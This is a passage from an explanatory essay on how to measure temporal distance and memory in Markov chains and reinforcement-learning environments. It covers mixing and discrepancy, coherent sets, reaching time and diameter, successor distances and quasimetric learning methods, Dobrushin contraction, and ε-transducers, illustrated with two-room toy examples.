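Old readings can still be a bad basis for prediction. Kuznetsov and Mohri measure this separately with a *discrepancy*, the largest difference in expected error between one time and another for any forecasting rule under consideration. If the temperature starts at 0, the rule "always predict 0" has an expected squared error of 1 at the start and 101 after 1,000 steps. Their guarantees for learning from such data include both the discrepancy and the coefficient, because drift and dependence are different obstacles.

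Taking the worst case over calendar time makes mixing a strict condition. The agent with θₖ = 1/k does forget, but for any delay we can choose a starting time so late that the agent will almost certainly still be in the same room when the delay ends. β(a) is therefore ½ for every a, and the process isn't mixing by this definition. When β(a) does tend to 0, a long enough delay separates two moments at any date, as a fixed unit of distance requires, but the slowest period in the whole history determines that unit.

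Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2022), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, avoid this by giving every pair of times its own coefficient. They also allow the agent's actions to depend on its whole history. Their weak mixing coefficient for times i and j compares two runs with the same history before i but different states or actions at i, and measures the largest resulting difference in the probability of any event from time j onwards. Such coefficients can describe an agent that forgets quickly in one period and slowly in another, but they don't give a single rate for converting steps into distance.

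### Coherent sets in place of slow variables

Slow variables also need a replacement when the transition table changes from step to step. One can multiply the tables for a chosen window of time to get a matrix, P, which gives the probability of going from each state at the start of the window to each state at the end. The eigenvectors of P are no longer the right tool, because they compare a variable at the start of the window with the same variable at the end, and whatever persists may have moved or changed shape in between.

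Froyland, Santitissadeekorn and Monahan (2010), in *Transport in time-dependent dynamical systems*, look instead for two variables, one for the state at the start and one for the state at the end. Each must have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them must be as high as possible. Let pᵢ be the probability of starting in state i and qⱼ the probability of ending in state j. The answer comes from the matrix with entries

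√pᵢ · Pᵢⱼ / √qⱼ.

The *singular values* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions. Each has a vector for the direction before stretching and one for the direction after. Here the largest singular value is always 1 and corresponds to the constant variable. The second largest is the highest possible correlation, and dividing the entries of its two vectors by √pᵢ and √qⱼ gives the variables at the start and the end that have this correlation.

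Cutting each variable at a threshold gives a pair of *finite-time coherent sets*, where most of what begins in the first set ends in the second. In a deterministic flow, any set would form a perfect pair with the set the flow carries it to, however thin and tangled that second set became. The method therefore looks only for pairs that remain coherent under a little random disturbance. *Computation and optimal perturbation of finite-time coherent sets for aperiodic flows* (2019) describes coherent sets as sets that mostly return to themselves when the noisy process runs forwards and then backwards.

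Froyland and colleagues tested the method on the Antarctic polar vortex, a mass of rotating air that mixes little with its surroundings in winter. They divided the atmosphere south of 30 degrees into 13,471 boxes and followed 100 points from each between 1 and 14 September 2008. They found a set for each date, and 99.1% of the air in the first set ended up in the second. A standard method from atmospheric science, based on a measure of the air's rotation, gave a similar region that kept 98.4% of its air. The agreement between the methods is more persuasive than the small improvement. *An analytic framework for identifying finite-time coherent sets in time-dependent dynamical systems* (Froyland, 2012) extends the approach to general Markov processes, so it isn't limited to fluids.

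The four corners show how much the choice of window matters. Suppose the agent starts in a random corner and behaves the same way throughout, but building work changes the doors after step 100. Before the work, the agent switches rooms with probability 0.01 and switches ends with probability 0.05. After the work, the two probabilities swap. The table gives the correlation between each variable's value just before the window and its value at the end of the window.

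| Window | Room | North or south end |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 20 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Steps 91 to 100 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Steps 91 to 120 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Steps 101 to 120 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The room is the most persistent variable in the first two windows, and the end is the most persistent in the others. Which variable persists most depends on the window's length when the window begins at step 91, and on its starting step when it lasts 20 steps. An observer would therefore have to choose a start and a length before making a short list of persistent variables. In general, the result also depends on p, the distribution over states at the start of the window.

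Distances over successive windows don't combine simply either. The best correlation is 0.82 for steps 91 to 100 and 0.67 for steps 101 to 120. If the same variable had been the best in both windows, the correlation over all 30 steps would have been 0.55, but it is only 0.23. More information is lost over the whole period than the two parts suggest, because the variable that persists in one part fades in the other.

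### Estimating memory from one history

All these measures assume known probabilities, but an agent usually has only one history from which to estimate them. Long memory and drift can then look very similar. Suppose someone records which room an occupant is in for 1,000 steps. The occupant is in room A about 90% of the time in the first half and 10% in the second, with no other pattern.

One explanation is a single permanent change at step 500, with every step otherwise an independent draw, so the dependence coefficients are 0. Another is that the occupant has a hidden preference for one room, which reverses with probability 0.001 per step, so old observations help to predict the room hundreds of steps ahead. Under the first explanation, correlations calculated from the whole record as though nothing had changed are about 0.64 at a delay of one step and 0.50 at a delay of 100. Under the second,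 the true correlations are 0.64 and 0.52. But if the occupant now prefers B, the probability of B in another 1,000 steps is 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.55 under the second.

More data would help if one could assume that the process is fixed and keeps revisiting its states. A record of 100,000 steps would contain about a hundred reversals under the second explanation and only one under the first. Kuznetsov and Mohri note that, for Markov chains, one can estimate upper limits on the mixing coefficients from data. Banerjee and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the environment's response to each action stays fixed while the agent's policy may change. One can then estimate P(y | x, a) by counting how often action a in state x led to y. Their guarantees require that the agent keep returning to every combination of state and action within a bounded expected time, and that the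 effect of its history fade. They warn that no general result shows this effect fades quickly when the policy depends on history. One also can't detect a change in the environment from these counts, because the method assumes there is none.

Another approach is to assume that the drift is limited. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2015) derived learning guarantees that require neither stationarity nor mixing. These guarantees rely on a discrepancy that one can estimate from data under mild assumptions. Some such assumption is unavoidable because a change that hasn't begun doesn't appear in any record.

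Repeated runs offer the most direct test. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) ran the same simulated society many times from the same starting conditions and found that some pairings between agents recurred. According to the paper, open-ended simulations often rest on a single run or a few pooled ones. Copies of the occupant in identical buildings would all switch to B at step 500 if building work caused the switch, but at different times if a private preference did. This test assumes that the copies don't share a hidden cause, such as the weather, which would make them change together and look like drift.

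## The least time in which any policy can get from one state to another

In a Markov decision process, the *reaching time* from state x to state y, written h(x, y), is the least expected number of steps in which any policy can get from x to y. It doesn't depend on the policy the agent actually follows, just as the driving time between two towns by the fastest route doesn't depend on which route a driver usually takes.

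In the two-room world with reliable actions, the reaching time from A to B is one step. With the slippery floor, where every action fails one time in a hundred, it is 1/0.99, or about 1.01 steps. Neither number depends on how often the occupant actually moves.

Reaching time also distinguishes between buildings that look identical in a record of which room the occupant is in at each step. In one building, the occupant crosses on one step in a hundred because it rarely tries. In another, it tries at every step, but the door opens only one time in a hundred. The induced chains are the same, with a mixing time of 35 steps, but the reaching time is 1 step in the first building and 100 in the second.

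Reaching times obey the *triangle inequality*, h(x, z) ≤ h(x, y) + h(y, z). Suppose an agent takes the fastest route from x to y and then the fastest route from y to z. The first part takes h(x, y) steps on average. The second takes h(y, z) on average however the first part went, because only the current state affects what happens next. If the agent passes through z early, the trip is shorter. The combined plan is a policy (it has to remember whether it has visited y), so the best policy for getting from x to z can't be slower.

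A *quasimetric* is a distance that is never negative, is zero only from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. An ordinary metric must also be the same in both directions, but reaching times can differ, as when climbing a mountain takes longer than sliding down it. With the partner who never forgives, no policy can restore cooperation after a defection, so the reaching time back is infinite. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) point out in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that getting from one state to another may be a completely different task from getting back, and that the distance should reflect this.

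### The diameter of an environment

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *diameter* D of a Markov decision process as the longest reaching time between any two of its states. It is 1 for the two rooms with reliable actions and 100 for the building with the stubborn door. The diameter therefore describes each environment with a single number and doesn't require a reference policy.

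The diameter is finite exactly when, for every pair of states, some policy can get from the first to the second. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls such processes *communicating*, the standard name. This condition is much weaker than requiring every policy to mix. The two-room world is communicating even though "always stay" and "always switch" never mix.

Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter to measure how hard an environment is to learn. A learner's *regret* is the reward it loses over T steps compared with the best policy. With S states and A actions per state, their algorithm's regret is at most about DS√(AT), ignoring constants and logarithms, and no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(DSAT). The diameter matters because a learner that tries something new may land in a bad part of the environment and need about D steps to get out. In the conference version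 of the paper, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner prove this lower limit with an environment much like the second building, where almost every action crosses between two states with the same small probability δ and the diameter is 1/δ. They also argue that the diameter is a more natural measure than the mixing time.

*REGAL* (2012) compares the diameter with two older quantities, one based on the policies that earn the most reward and the other on the slowest policies. Neither can be smaller than the diameter, and both have the same problems as a reference policy. If the agent earns a reward only in A, the best policy never goes to B, so the first quantity is infinite for the two rooms. The second is also infinite, because an agent that follows "always stay" never leaves its room.

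### The successor distance

If distance is measured by expected time, it is infinite whenever the agent might never arrive, however small the risk. Averaging only over the trips that arrive doesn't work either, because these averages can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose an agent leaving x is equally likely to reach y in one step or z in ten, and that from y it reaches z in one step with probability 0.01 and otherwise never. Successful trips from x to y and from y to z take one step each, but successful trips from x to z take 9.9 steps on average.

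The *successor distance* avoids both problems. Let H be the number of steps until an agent that follows policy π from x first arrives in y. With a discount factor γ below 1, the discount at arrival is γᴴ, or zero if the agent never arrives. The distance for that policy is

d(x, y; π) = −log E[γᴴ],

where E stands for the expected value. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, introduced this distance in an equivalent form. They take the expected discounted number of future visits to y for an agent that starts in y, divide it by the number for an agent that starts in x, and take the logarithm. The two forms agree because an agent from x must first arrive in y, and from then on its visits continue as if it had started there. These visit counts are entries of the successor representation, so the earlier figures for θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.95 give a successor distance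 between the rooms of log(17.2/2.8), or about 1.8.

The triangle inequality follows much as before. On a trip from x to z through y, the expected discount is the product of the expected discounts for the two parts. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Going through y is only one way to reach z, so the distance from x to z is at most that sum.

Myers and colleagues' main definition then takes the minimum over policies:

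d*(x, y) = the minimum of d(x, y; π) over all policies π.

For the two rooms, an agent that switches with probability θ at each step has an expected discount of θγ/(1 − γ(1 − θ)) on arrival. The table uses γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Expected discount at arrival | Successor distance | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 | 0.497 | 0.70 | 100 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.02 | 2 |
| θ = 1 (the best policy) | 0.990 | 0.01 | 1 |

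Each row gives the distance for one policy, and only the last row gives d*, which is 0.01 for all three occupants. Each step of a fixed-length trip adds about 0.01, so a distance of 0.70 corresponds to a trip of 69 steps. This is less than the average of 100 steps because discounting gives little weight to very long waits.

The discount factor can also change which of two goals is closer. Suppose an agent can try for one goal that it reaches in the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never reaches, or for another that it is certain to reach in exactly 20 steps. The risky goal is closer when γ = 0.99, at a distance of 0.12 against 0.20, but the certain goal is closer when γ = 0.999, at 0.02 against 0.11.

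Both versions of the successor distance are in use. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the version for one policy to encourage exploration. The agent gets a bonus for reaching states far from any it has visited in the current episode. In the hardest of the paper's maze tasks, it learned about twice as fast as the best earlier method. But the distance depends on the agent's current policy, so it can change as the agent learns.

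The least times between states generally don't describe the experience of any single agent. In a row of three rooms, an agent in the middle reaches the left room fastest by going left and the right room fastest by going right. No policy that depends only on the current room can do both. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about goals in general.

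### Learning the best distance from other policies' records

Recorded experience rarely comes from a policy that always took the fastest route. *Quasimetric reinforcement learning*, a method from 2023, can still find the fastest routes if each action always has the same result in a given state. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) explains how it works. A neural network assigns a distance to each pair of states, and these distances always satisfy the triangle inequality. Training makes the distances as large as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step to at most 1. With enough data, each distance grows until it equals the length of the shortest route.

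For the two rooms, the method needs only one recorded crossing in each direction to learn a distance of 1, even if the occupant waited a hundred steps before each. But it would also learn a distance of 1 for the building with the stubborn door, where the reaching time is 100, because a record from that building also contains one-step crossings and the method ignores the failed attempts.

Yamada and colleagues' method, ReQRL, also assumes predictable actions, but it estimates what an agent can achieve with short sequences of actions. For example, a car can't drive sideways, but it can turn, drive forward, turn back and reverse. If it spends time t on each step, it ends up facing the same way but shifted sideways by about t². A shift of 0.01 units takes about 0.4 units of time, and a shift a hundred times smaller still takes about 0.04. ReQRL mostly beat earlier quasimetric methods on OGBench,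 a collection of tasks where agents must learn to reach goals from fixed recordings.

Contrastive methods can work when transitions are random. They learn from recordings how likely one state is to lead to another, but those likelihoods depend on the policy that made the recordings. Myers and colleagues defined their distance in 2024 as a minimum over policies, yet their training method recovers the data collector's distance, which for an occupant with θ = 0.01 would be 0.70, not 0.01. Later papers by overlapping teams acknowledge this. The 2025 paper on quasimetric representations notes that such methods often estimate the distance for the policy that collected the data. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write that contrastive learning can recover the behaviour distance but not the optimal one.

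The triangle inequality can't fix this by itself, because the data collector's distances satisfy it too. The 2025 paper on quasimetric representations therefore adds two conditions in a method called TMD. The first is that choosing an action takes no time, so by the triangle inequality, a state can't be farther from the goal than it would be after the best available action. The second is that the distance after an action must agree with the average discount over the states that might come next, which accounts for chance. The paper proves that repeatedly imposing these conditions leads to the optimal successor distance if the recordings cover every state and action.

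TMD's results in practice are mixed. In an OGBench maze with random teleports, where a simulated four-legged robot learned from exploratory data, TMD reached 49.6% of its goals, compared with 2.3% for quasimetric reinforcement learning and 0.2% for the contrastive method from 2024. In a simpler teleport maze, TMD reached 29.3%, less than plain imitation of the recordings (31.5%) and a method without a quasimetric (44.4%).

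Zheng and colleagues' method, MQE, compares states that are many steps apart in the recordings instead of relying on single steps. It averaged 36.3% over 95 OGBench tasks, against 13.0% for TMD and 18.7% for the best other method. With a real robot arm, it moved four objects in a row in 2 of 15 attempts, while the three other methods never did. But its theory guarantees only that the learned policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that methods of this type can do badly when the assumed quasimetric structure doesn't fit the problem.

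These scores measure how often agents reach their goals, not how accurate the distances are. *NFTR* (2026) explicitly separates the two and uses the triangle inequality to help choose intermediate goals, whether or not the learned distance is accurate. In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train a distance on the agent's own arrival times but don't let the policy follow it directly, because a risky action that once reached the goal quickly may usually fail. Their agent also predicts when it will arrive and how long it will stay near the goal.

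An agent can't get reaching times directly from an accurate model of the world. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that two models can predict equally well but differ in which of two goals is closer by straight-line distance in their internal representations. They test planners on tasks including TwoRoom, where points on either side of a wall are close in space but far apart in time because the only route is through a doorway. On the shorter version of the task, three standard planners reached 64% to 95% of their goals when they used the internal distance, and at least 94% when they used a learned estimate of the remaining time. On the longer version, the learned estimate raised one planner's success rate from 13% to 73% with one world model but made little difference with another.

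### What the minimum still depends on

The least time over all policies depends on what the agent can do, not on what it usually does. Extra ways to stay in a room made a uniformly random agent slower to mix, but they leave the reaching time at one step because the best policy ignores them. Actions that lead to new places can shorten the least time. In a building with 1,000 rooms, two exits per room and reliable actions, some trips must take at least nine steps, since an agent can get to at most 511 rooms in eight. If every room had a lift to every other, one step would always be enough. Auer and colleagues show that, in general, with S states and A actions, the diameter can't be much less than the logarithm of S to base A.

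The available actions also depend on how an agent makes decisions. *Exploration--Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) extends the diameter to agents that choose among *options*, routines that can last several steps. If an occupant's only routine for leaving is to wait nine steps and then switch, its reaching time is ten steps. Premise 3 can therefore hold for reaching time only among agents with the same abilities, even if their goals and habits differ.

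The least time also depends on how states are defined. Finer states are generally harder to reach. The agent that jumps to a random one of 1,000 rooms at every step needs 1,000 steps on average to find a particular room but only two to find an even-numbered one. If each state included a complete record of the past, the agent could never return to an earlier state, and the time to get back would be infinite.

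The triangle inequality also requires a fixed environment. If a bridge between y and z closes while the agent is on its way to y, both parts of the trip can look short at the start even though the whole trip is long. Adding the date to the state restores the inequality, but then the agent can never reach an earlier state. Jaksch and colleagues allow a limited number of changes in one of their results, but the diameter must stay below the same limit after each change.

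Very rare events can determine the least time between two states, even in a fixed environment. In an example from *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the diameter is 1/ε if a certain transition has a small probability ε, but infinite if it has probability zero. A learner that has never seen the transition can't easily tell these cases apart.

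### Reaching time and loss of information

The argument for elapsed time applies only to a distance over which information disappears. Reaching time measures how soon an agent could bring about a state, not how long that state continues to make a difference.

A short reaching time puts no upper limit on how long information lasts. A light switch is one step from its other position, but it may keep its setting for years if everyone leaves it alone. If an accident flips it with probability 0.000001 per step, its mixing time is about 347,000 steps, although its reaching time is still 1. The occupant with θ = 0.001 is a milder case, since it rarely leaves its room even though it could at any time.

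The agent that jumps among 1,000 rooms shows the reverse. It mixes in one step, but its reaching time to any other room is 1,000 steps, because jumping is its only action and no policy can do better. With n rooms, the mixing time is still one step, while the reaching time is n. Neither quantity bounds the other in general, even up to a constant factor. The successor distance doesn't solve the problem, since for 1,000 rooms and γ = 0.99 it corresponds to a trip of about 240 steps.

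The comparison uses the mixing time of particular policies, so it doesn't establish whether an agent could preserve or erase information by choosing its policy well. The diameter does limit every policy in one special case, when all actions are reliable and a single step can undo any move. The earlier argument about the graph diameter then applies to D, so under any policy two copies that start D apart need at least D/2 steps before they can be in the same place. In a corridor of 100 rooms, where D is 99, no policy can erase the difference between starting at one end and at the other in fewer than 50 steps. This limit doesn't apply to the jumping agent, because it can land anywhere in one step, even though it can't choose where.

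### The shortest delay before an action has any effect

An agent's actions also need a minimum time to influence a variable. For a choice between two actions, the *shortest causal delay* to a variable is the smallest number of steps after which the choice could change the probabilities of that variable's values, considering every way the agent could act in between. If heat passes through one layer of air per step and 20 layers separate a toaster from a thermometer, nothing the agent does with the toaster can affect the thermometer in fewer than 20 steps. No policy can shorten this delay, because it follows from the environment's transition probabilities and the available actions.

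We can find, without considering policies, a lower limit on the delay before an action affects a variable. We draw an arrow from the action, and from each variable, to every variable it helps determine one step later. The delay is at least the number of arrows on the shortest path from the action to the variable. It may be longer, because effects along different paths can cancel out.

The delay limits how soon an action can influence something, but the action can still provide information about it immediately. If an occupant turns on the heating whenever they see frost on the window, that choice is evidence of a low reading on the thermometer outside, because the cold affects both. Isolating influence requires comparing different actions in the same circumstances.

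Even for influence, the delay is only a lower limit on temporal distance. In the two-room world the delay is one step, because the choice to stay or switch affects which room the agent is in next. The effect may then vanish at once, if the agent picks its following room with a coin toss, or last indefinitely, if the agent stays put.

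## Whether the past is forgotten under every policy

A distance based on forgetting needs a time after which the past no longer matters, whatever the agent does, whereas the shortest causal delay is a time before which an action cannot matter. The strictest approach is to require that the past be forgotten under every policy. One alternative is to fix the list of actions in advance and measure how long the environment alone retains the effects of the past. Another is to measure how long the starting point restricts what the agent could still achieve.

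### Contraction at every step

Suppose that two copies of an agent start in different states and follow the same policy, which depends only on the current state. After one step, the copies' distributions are two rows of the transition table P. The *Dobrushin coefficient*, τ(P), is the largest total variation distance between any two rows. It can also be written as

τ(P) = 1 − the smallest overlap between two rows,

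where the overlap of rows x and y is the sum, over all states z, of the smaller of P(x, z) and P(y, z). A table is *scrambling* if τ(P) is less than 1, which means that any two states have at least one possible next state in common.

The coefficient applies to policies that change over time. If the agent uses table P at one step and table Q at the next, then τ(PQ) ≤ τ(P)τ(Q). If every available table has a coefficient of at most c, the difference between the copies after t steps is at most cᵗ, whichever tables the agent uses, in any order.

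In the two-room world, an agent that leaves A with probability α and B with probability β has a coefficient of |1 − α − β|. Suppose the building keeps both probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the agent does. The coefficient is at most 0.8, so the difference between the two starts after t steps is at most 0.8ᵗ, which falls below a quarter after 7 steps.

We can interpret the limit of 0.8 by supposing that, on one step in five, a coin toss determines the agent's next room regardless of its choice. On the other steps the agent goes wherever it likes, so its probability of being in A next can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If both copies receive the same coin tosses, the first toss puts them in the same room, and from then on they can move together because they follow the same policy. The probability that no toss has happened after t steps is 0.8ᵗ.

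A single reliable action removes this limit. If staying put always succeeds, its table has a 1 where a room leads to itself and a 0 everywhere else, which gives a coefficient of 1. An agent that always stays put then never forgets where it started, however noisy its other actions are. Such actions are common in real environments, since people can usually leave things as they are.

### Sequences of policies

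Two states may have no next state in common and still lead to a common state a few steps later. The general condition therefore requires that, for some number of steps L, every product of L transition tables is scrambling, even when the tables come from different policies. The difference between any two starts then shrinks by at least a fixed factor every L steps.

Lee (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, shows that this condition affects how quickly a standard planning method finds the best policy. The method, Q-value iteration, keeps an estimate of the discounted future reward for each action in each state and updates them all every round. It is usually guaranteed that the largest error is multiplied by at most the discount factor γ each round. But adding the same number to every estimate doesn't change which action looks best, so only the differences between the errors matter for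 choosing actions. Each round, the method in effect multiplies the errors by γ and by the transition table of some policy. If the starting state is forgotten under every sequence of policies, the differences therefore shrink faster than γ alone would imply.

Lee measures the slowest possible fading with the *joint spectral radius*, the largest factor per step by which long products of matrices from a given set, in any order, can stretch a vector. Lee first removes the direction in which all entries are equal, since it doesn't distinguish between states. For a single policy, the radius is then γ times the size of the second eigenvalue. For the whole set of policies, it is below γ exactly when every product of some fixed length L is scrambling. If every pair of rows in each of these products overlaps by at least η, the radius is at most γ(1 − η)^(1/L).

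The joint spectral radius is hard to compute in general, but Lee gives simple conditions that bound it. For example, if every action in every state leads to one particular state with probability at least p, the radius is at most γ(1 − p). Lee's numerical example has three states and two actions. Whatever states the two copies are in and whatever actions they take, their next-state distributions overlap by at least 0.4, so each step multiplies the difference by at most 0.6 under every policy. The best policy has a second eigenvalue of 0.56, so in this example the bound for all policies is close to the rate for that one.

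The condition requires every fixed policy to have a single recurrent class and no periodic behaviour, which is already restrictive. Lee adds that it is still not enough if the agent can switch between policies.

The four corners provide an example. Suppose the agent has only two actions:

- *Copy to end* takes it to the north end if it is in A and to the south end if it is in B. A coin toss determines which room it ends up in.
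- *Copy to room* takes it to A if it is at the north end and to B if it is at the south end. A coin toss determines which end of that room it goes to.

Assigning one of these actions to each corner gives 16 policies, and all of them mix. But suppose the agent alternates between the actions, beginning with *copy to end*. The first step records the starting room in the agent's choice of end, and the second step turns that choice back into a room. After any even number of steps, the agent is in the room where it started. It can do this with only a clock that shows whether the step number is odd or even, without remembering the room. Every fixed policy has a second eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size, but the joint spectral radius (without discounting) is exactly 1.

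### An agent that remembers its first room

Products of transition tables cover policies that change with time, but not policies that use memory. In the earlier building, where the crossing probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9, an agent could write down its first room and, at every step, move to that room, or stay if it is already there, with probability 0.9.

The agent leaves its favourite room, the one it started in, with probability 0.1 and the other room with probability 0.9, which keeps it within the building's limits. Whichever room is the favourite, the induced chain mixes in one step. Yet if the agent started in A, its probability of being in A is 0.9 at every later step, and if it started in B, the probability is 0.1. The difference stays at 0.8 forever, whereas for agents without memory it would fall below a quarter after 7 steps.

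The earlier limit fails because the two copies have different notes. A coin toss still puts both copies in the same room, but they no longer move together afterwards. Each can return to its own first room at the next step at which the building doesn't interfere. The agent's notes preserve information about the start after the toss has removed all trace of it from the building, and the agent keeps acting on those notes.

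A faulty memory would eventually lose the trace. Suppose the note has a 1% chance of changing to the other room before each move. The difference between the two starts after t steps is then 0.8 × 0.98ᵗ, which takes 58 steps to fall below a quarter. How long the past lasts depends mainly on how reliable the notebook is, and a more reliable one could make it last arbitrarily long.

Including the note in the state, as with the agent that remembered its last three rooms, doesn't make the enlarged table scrambling, because two copies with different notes can't reach a common state while the notes last. Treating the notebook as part of the environment doesn't help either. Leaving a notebook alone reliably preserves its contents, so the condition fails for the same reason as when the agent can stay put.

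Requiring that the past be forgotten under every policy is therefore too strong for most agents of interest. The requirement can hold for agents without memory in a sufficiently noisy environment, but one bit of reliable memory breaks it if the agent's actions have any lasting influence.

### Fixing the actions in advance

We can separate the agent's memory from the environment's by imagining an experimenter who writes a list of actions before the start and gives it to both copies. The copies can't use their notes because they no longer choose their actions.

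Suppose *stay* and *switch* both fail one time in ten. Each *stay* on the list multiplies the gap between the copies' probabilities of being in A by 0.8, and each *switch* multiplies it by −0.8. The total variation distance after t steps is therefore 0.8ᵗ for every list. The lasting difference of 0.8 in the previous example came entirely from the agent's choices.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give a general theory of this kind of memory. They study channels, which turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs that may be partly random. For an agent's environment, the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations. Two histories of inputs and outputs are equivalent if, for every sequence of future inputs,

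P(future outputs | future inputs, first history) = P(future outputs | future inputs, second history).

Each set of equivalent histories is a *causal state*. The *ε-transducer* consists of these states and, for each state and input, the probabilities of the possible outputs and next states. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the causal states keep everything in the past that helps predict the outputs for given inputs, and that no other set of states can do this while storing less information on average.

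The building with unreliable actions has only two causal states, one for each current room. Two histories that end in A are equivalent even if one began in A and the other in B, because any given list of actions would then have the same effects. The agent's note makes no difference, because it influences which actions the agent will choose, and the definition compares histories under the same future actions. Barnett and Crutchfield suggest modelling a full cycle of perception and action as two transducers, each taking the other's outputs as its inputs. In that model, the note belongs to the agent's transducer.

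This separation works only if the future actions are imposed from outside. Suppose that an agent tries to switch rooms whenever it is in B and never when it is in A. Someone who learns that it tried to switch at step 10 can infer that it was in B just before, even though the action did not put it there. To avoid this problem, we can build up the probability of the future outputs as a product, one step at a time. The first factor is the probability of the next output given the history and the next input. The second is the probability of the following output given all of that and the following input, and so on. No factor is conditioned on a later action, and Barnett and Crutchfield show that the product is valid whenever the channel doesn't respond to future inputs.

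Researchers in reinforcement learning use a related idea, the *predictive state representation*, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001. It describes the current state by the answers to a set of tests. Each test consists of some future actions and observations, and its answer is the probability that those observations would follow if the agent took those actions. In the building with unreliable actions, it is enough to know the probability that the agent will be in A next if it tries to stay. This probability is 0.9 in one room and 0.1 in the other, and it determines the answers to all other tests. Like causal states, these predictions are conditional on given actions, so they leave out the agent's own plans.

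The two descriptions can differ greatly in size when the agent can't observe everything. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's channels has two hidden conditions. In the first, it copies its input. In the second, it sometimes reverses the input, and after a reversal it always returns to the first condition. An observer who sees a reversal therefore knows which condition the channel is in, but becomes less certain over the following steps. Each possible number of steps since the last reversal is a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many. They hold 2.71 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for the hidden condition. A predictive state representation never needs more tests than there are hidden conditions, so here it needs at most two. A large set of causal states doesn't imply a long memory, though, because nothing before the last reversal affects what this channel does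 next.

### Turning retained information into a duration

Causal states show what the environment retains at a given moment, but using time as a measure of distance also requires knowing how long the environment retains it. That duration can depend heavily on the list of actions.

Two of Barnett and Crutchfield's channels resemble buildings with two rooms, 0 and 1. In the *Feedback XOR Channel*, the output is 1 if exactly one of the current input and the previous output is 1. An input of 1 switches rooms and an input of 0 leaves the agent where it is, as in the two-room world with reliable actions. Anyone who knows the current room and every action taken, however many, can work out the starting room. In the *Feedback NOR Channel*, the output is 1 only if the current input and the previous output are both 0. An input of 0 switches rooms, but an input of 1 leads to room 0 from either room and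 so erases the past.

The usual measure of memory in this theory is the *statistical complexity*, the average information in the current causal state. It depends on the inputs. For the NOR channel, it is 0 bits if every input is 1, since the agent is then always in room 0, and 1 bit if the inputs alternate between 0 and 1. As a single number for each channel, Barnett and Crutchfield take the largest complexity that any input process can produce. This measures how much the channel can remember, but not for how long. It is 1 bit for both channels, although the XOR channel preserves the starting room under every list of inputs and the NOR channel loses it at the first input of 1.

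A measure of duration needs a similar choice. Suppose the agent has three reliable actions, *stay*, *switch* and *go to A*. The difference between the two starts is 1 until the first *go to A* on the list, and 0 from then on. In the worst case the list never includes that action, so the difference stays at 1 and the past is never forgotten. If each action on the list is equally likely to be any of the three, the average difference after t steps is (2/3)ᵗ, which falls below a quarter after 4 steps. If each action has only a one in a hundred chance of being *go to A*, this takes 138 steps. Choosing how to weight the lists amounts to choosing a reference policy, and is just as arbitrary.

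Fixing the actions also changes what counts as forgetting. An agent that tosses a coin at each step to choose between *stay* and *switch* mixes in one step, even if both actions are reliable. But the starting room can always be worked out from the current room and the list of actions. The ordinary mixing time counts the agent's random choices as noise, whereas this measure counts only noise from the environment. An environment can therefore seem to have a much longer memory when the actions are fixed than an agent in it would ever notice.

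### Actions nobody has tried

Usually an observer has to estimate the environment's responses from an agent's records. Barnett and Crutchfield say one can construct an ε-transducer from such records only if the inputs meet certain requirements. In particular, an observer can't learn from a record how the environment responds to an action that never occurs in it.

The counting method that Banerjee and colleagues study has nothing to count if the agent never took a certain action in a certain state, and a longer record of the same behaviour won't help. For example, if an occupant has never pressed a button on the wall, the record is equally compatible with a button that does nothing and one that moves the occupant to a random room.

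Discovering a new action adds new lists of actions without removing any old ones, so it can lengthen the longest memory over all lists but never shorten it. Records of the building with unreliable actions could show that the difference between the starts can fade as slowly as 0.8ᵗ, but they couldn't rule out slower fading, because an untried lever might hold the agent reliably in place. An upper limit on the environment's memory therefore always needs an assumption about what the untried actions do.

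Even when every action does occur, the amount of data needed to measure the same responses from the environment depends on the agent that collected it. With d states and k actions, Banerjee and colleagues find that this amount grows roughly in proportion to d²k if the effect of the agent's history fades fast enough. Under their weaker condition on fading, their guarantee requires an amount in proportion to d²k². With 20 actions, that is about 20 times as much data, leaving constants aside. They warn against assuming that the agent chose its actions without memory when it may have used memory.

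### The range of attainable probabilities

A different approach is to study what the agent could do rather than predict what it will do. For a given start and a later event, the *attainable range* is the set of probabilities the agent could give the event through its choice of policy. One can then ask when this range stops depending on the start.

De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) developed the mathematics in *Imprecise Markov Chains and Their Limit Behaviour* to help modellers who don't know a chain's transition probabilities exactly. An *imprecise Markov chain* assigns each state a set of possible distributions for the next state, where an ordinary chain assigns just one. The same theory applies to an agent if each set contains the distributions that the agent can produce by choosing an action, or by choosing at random among several.

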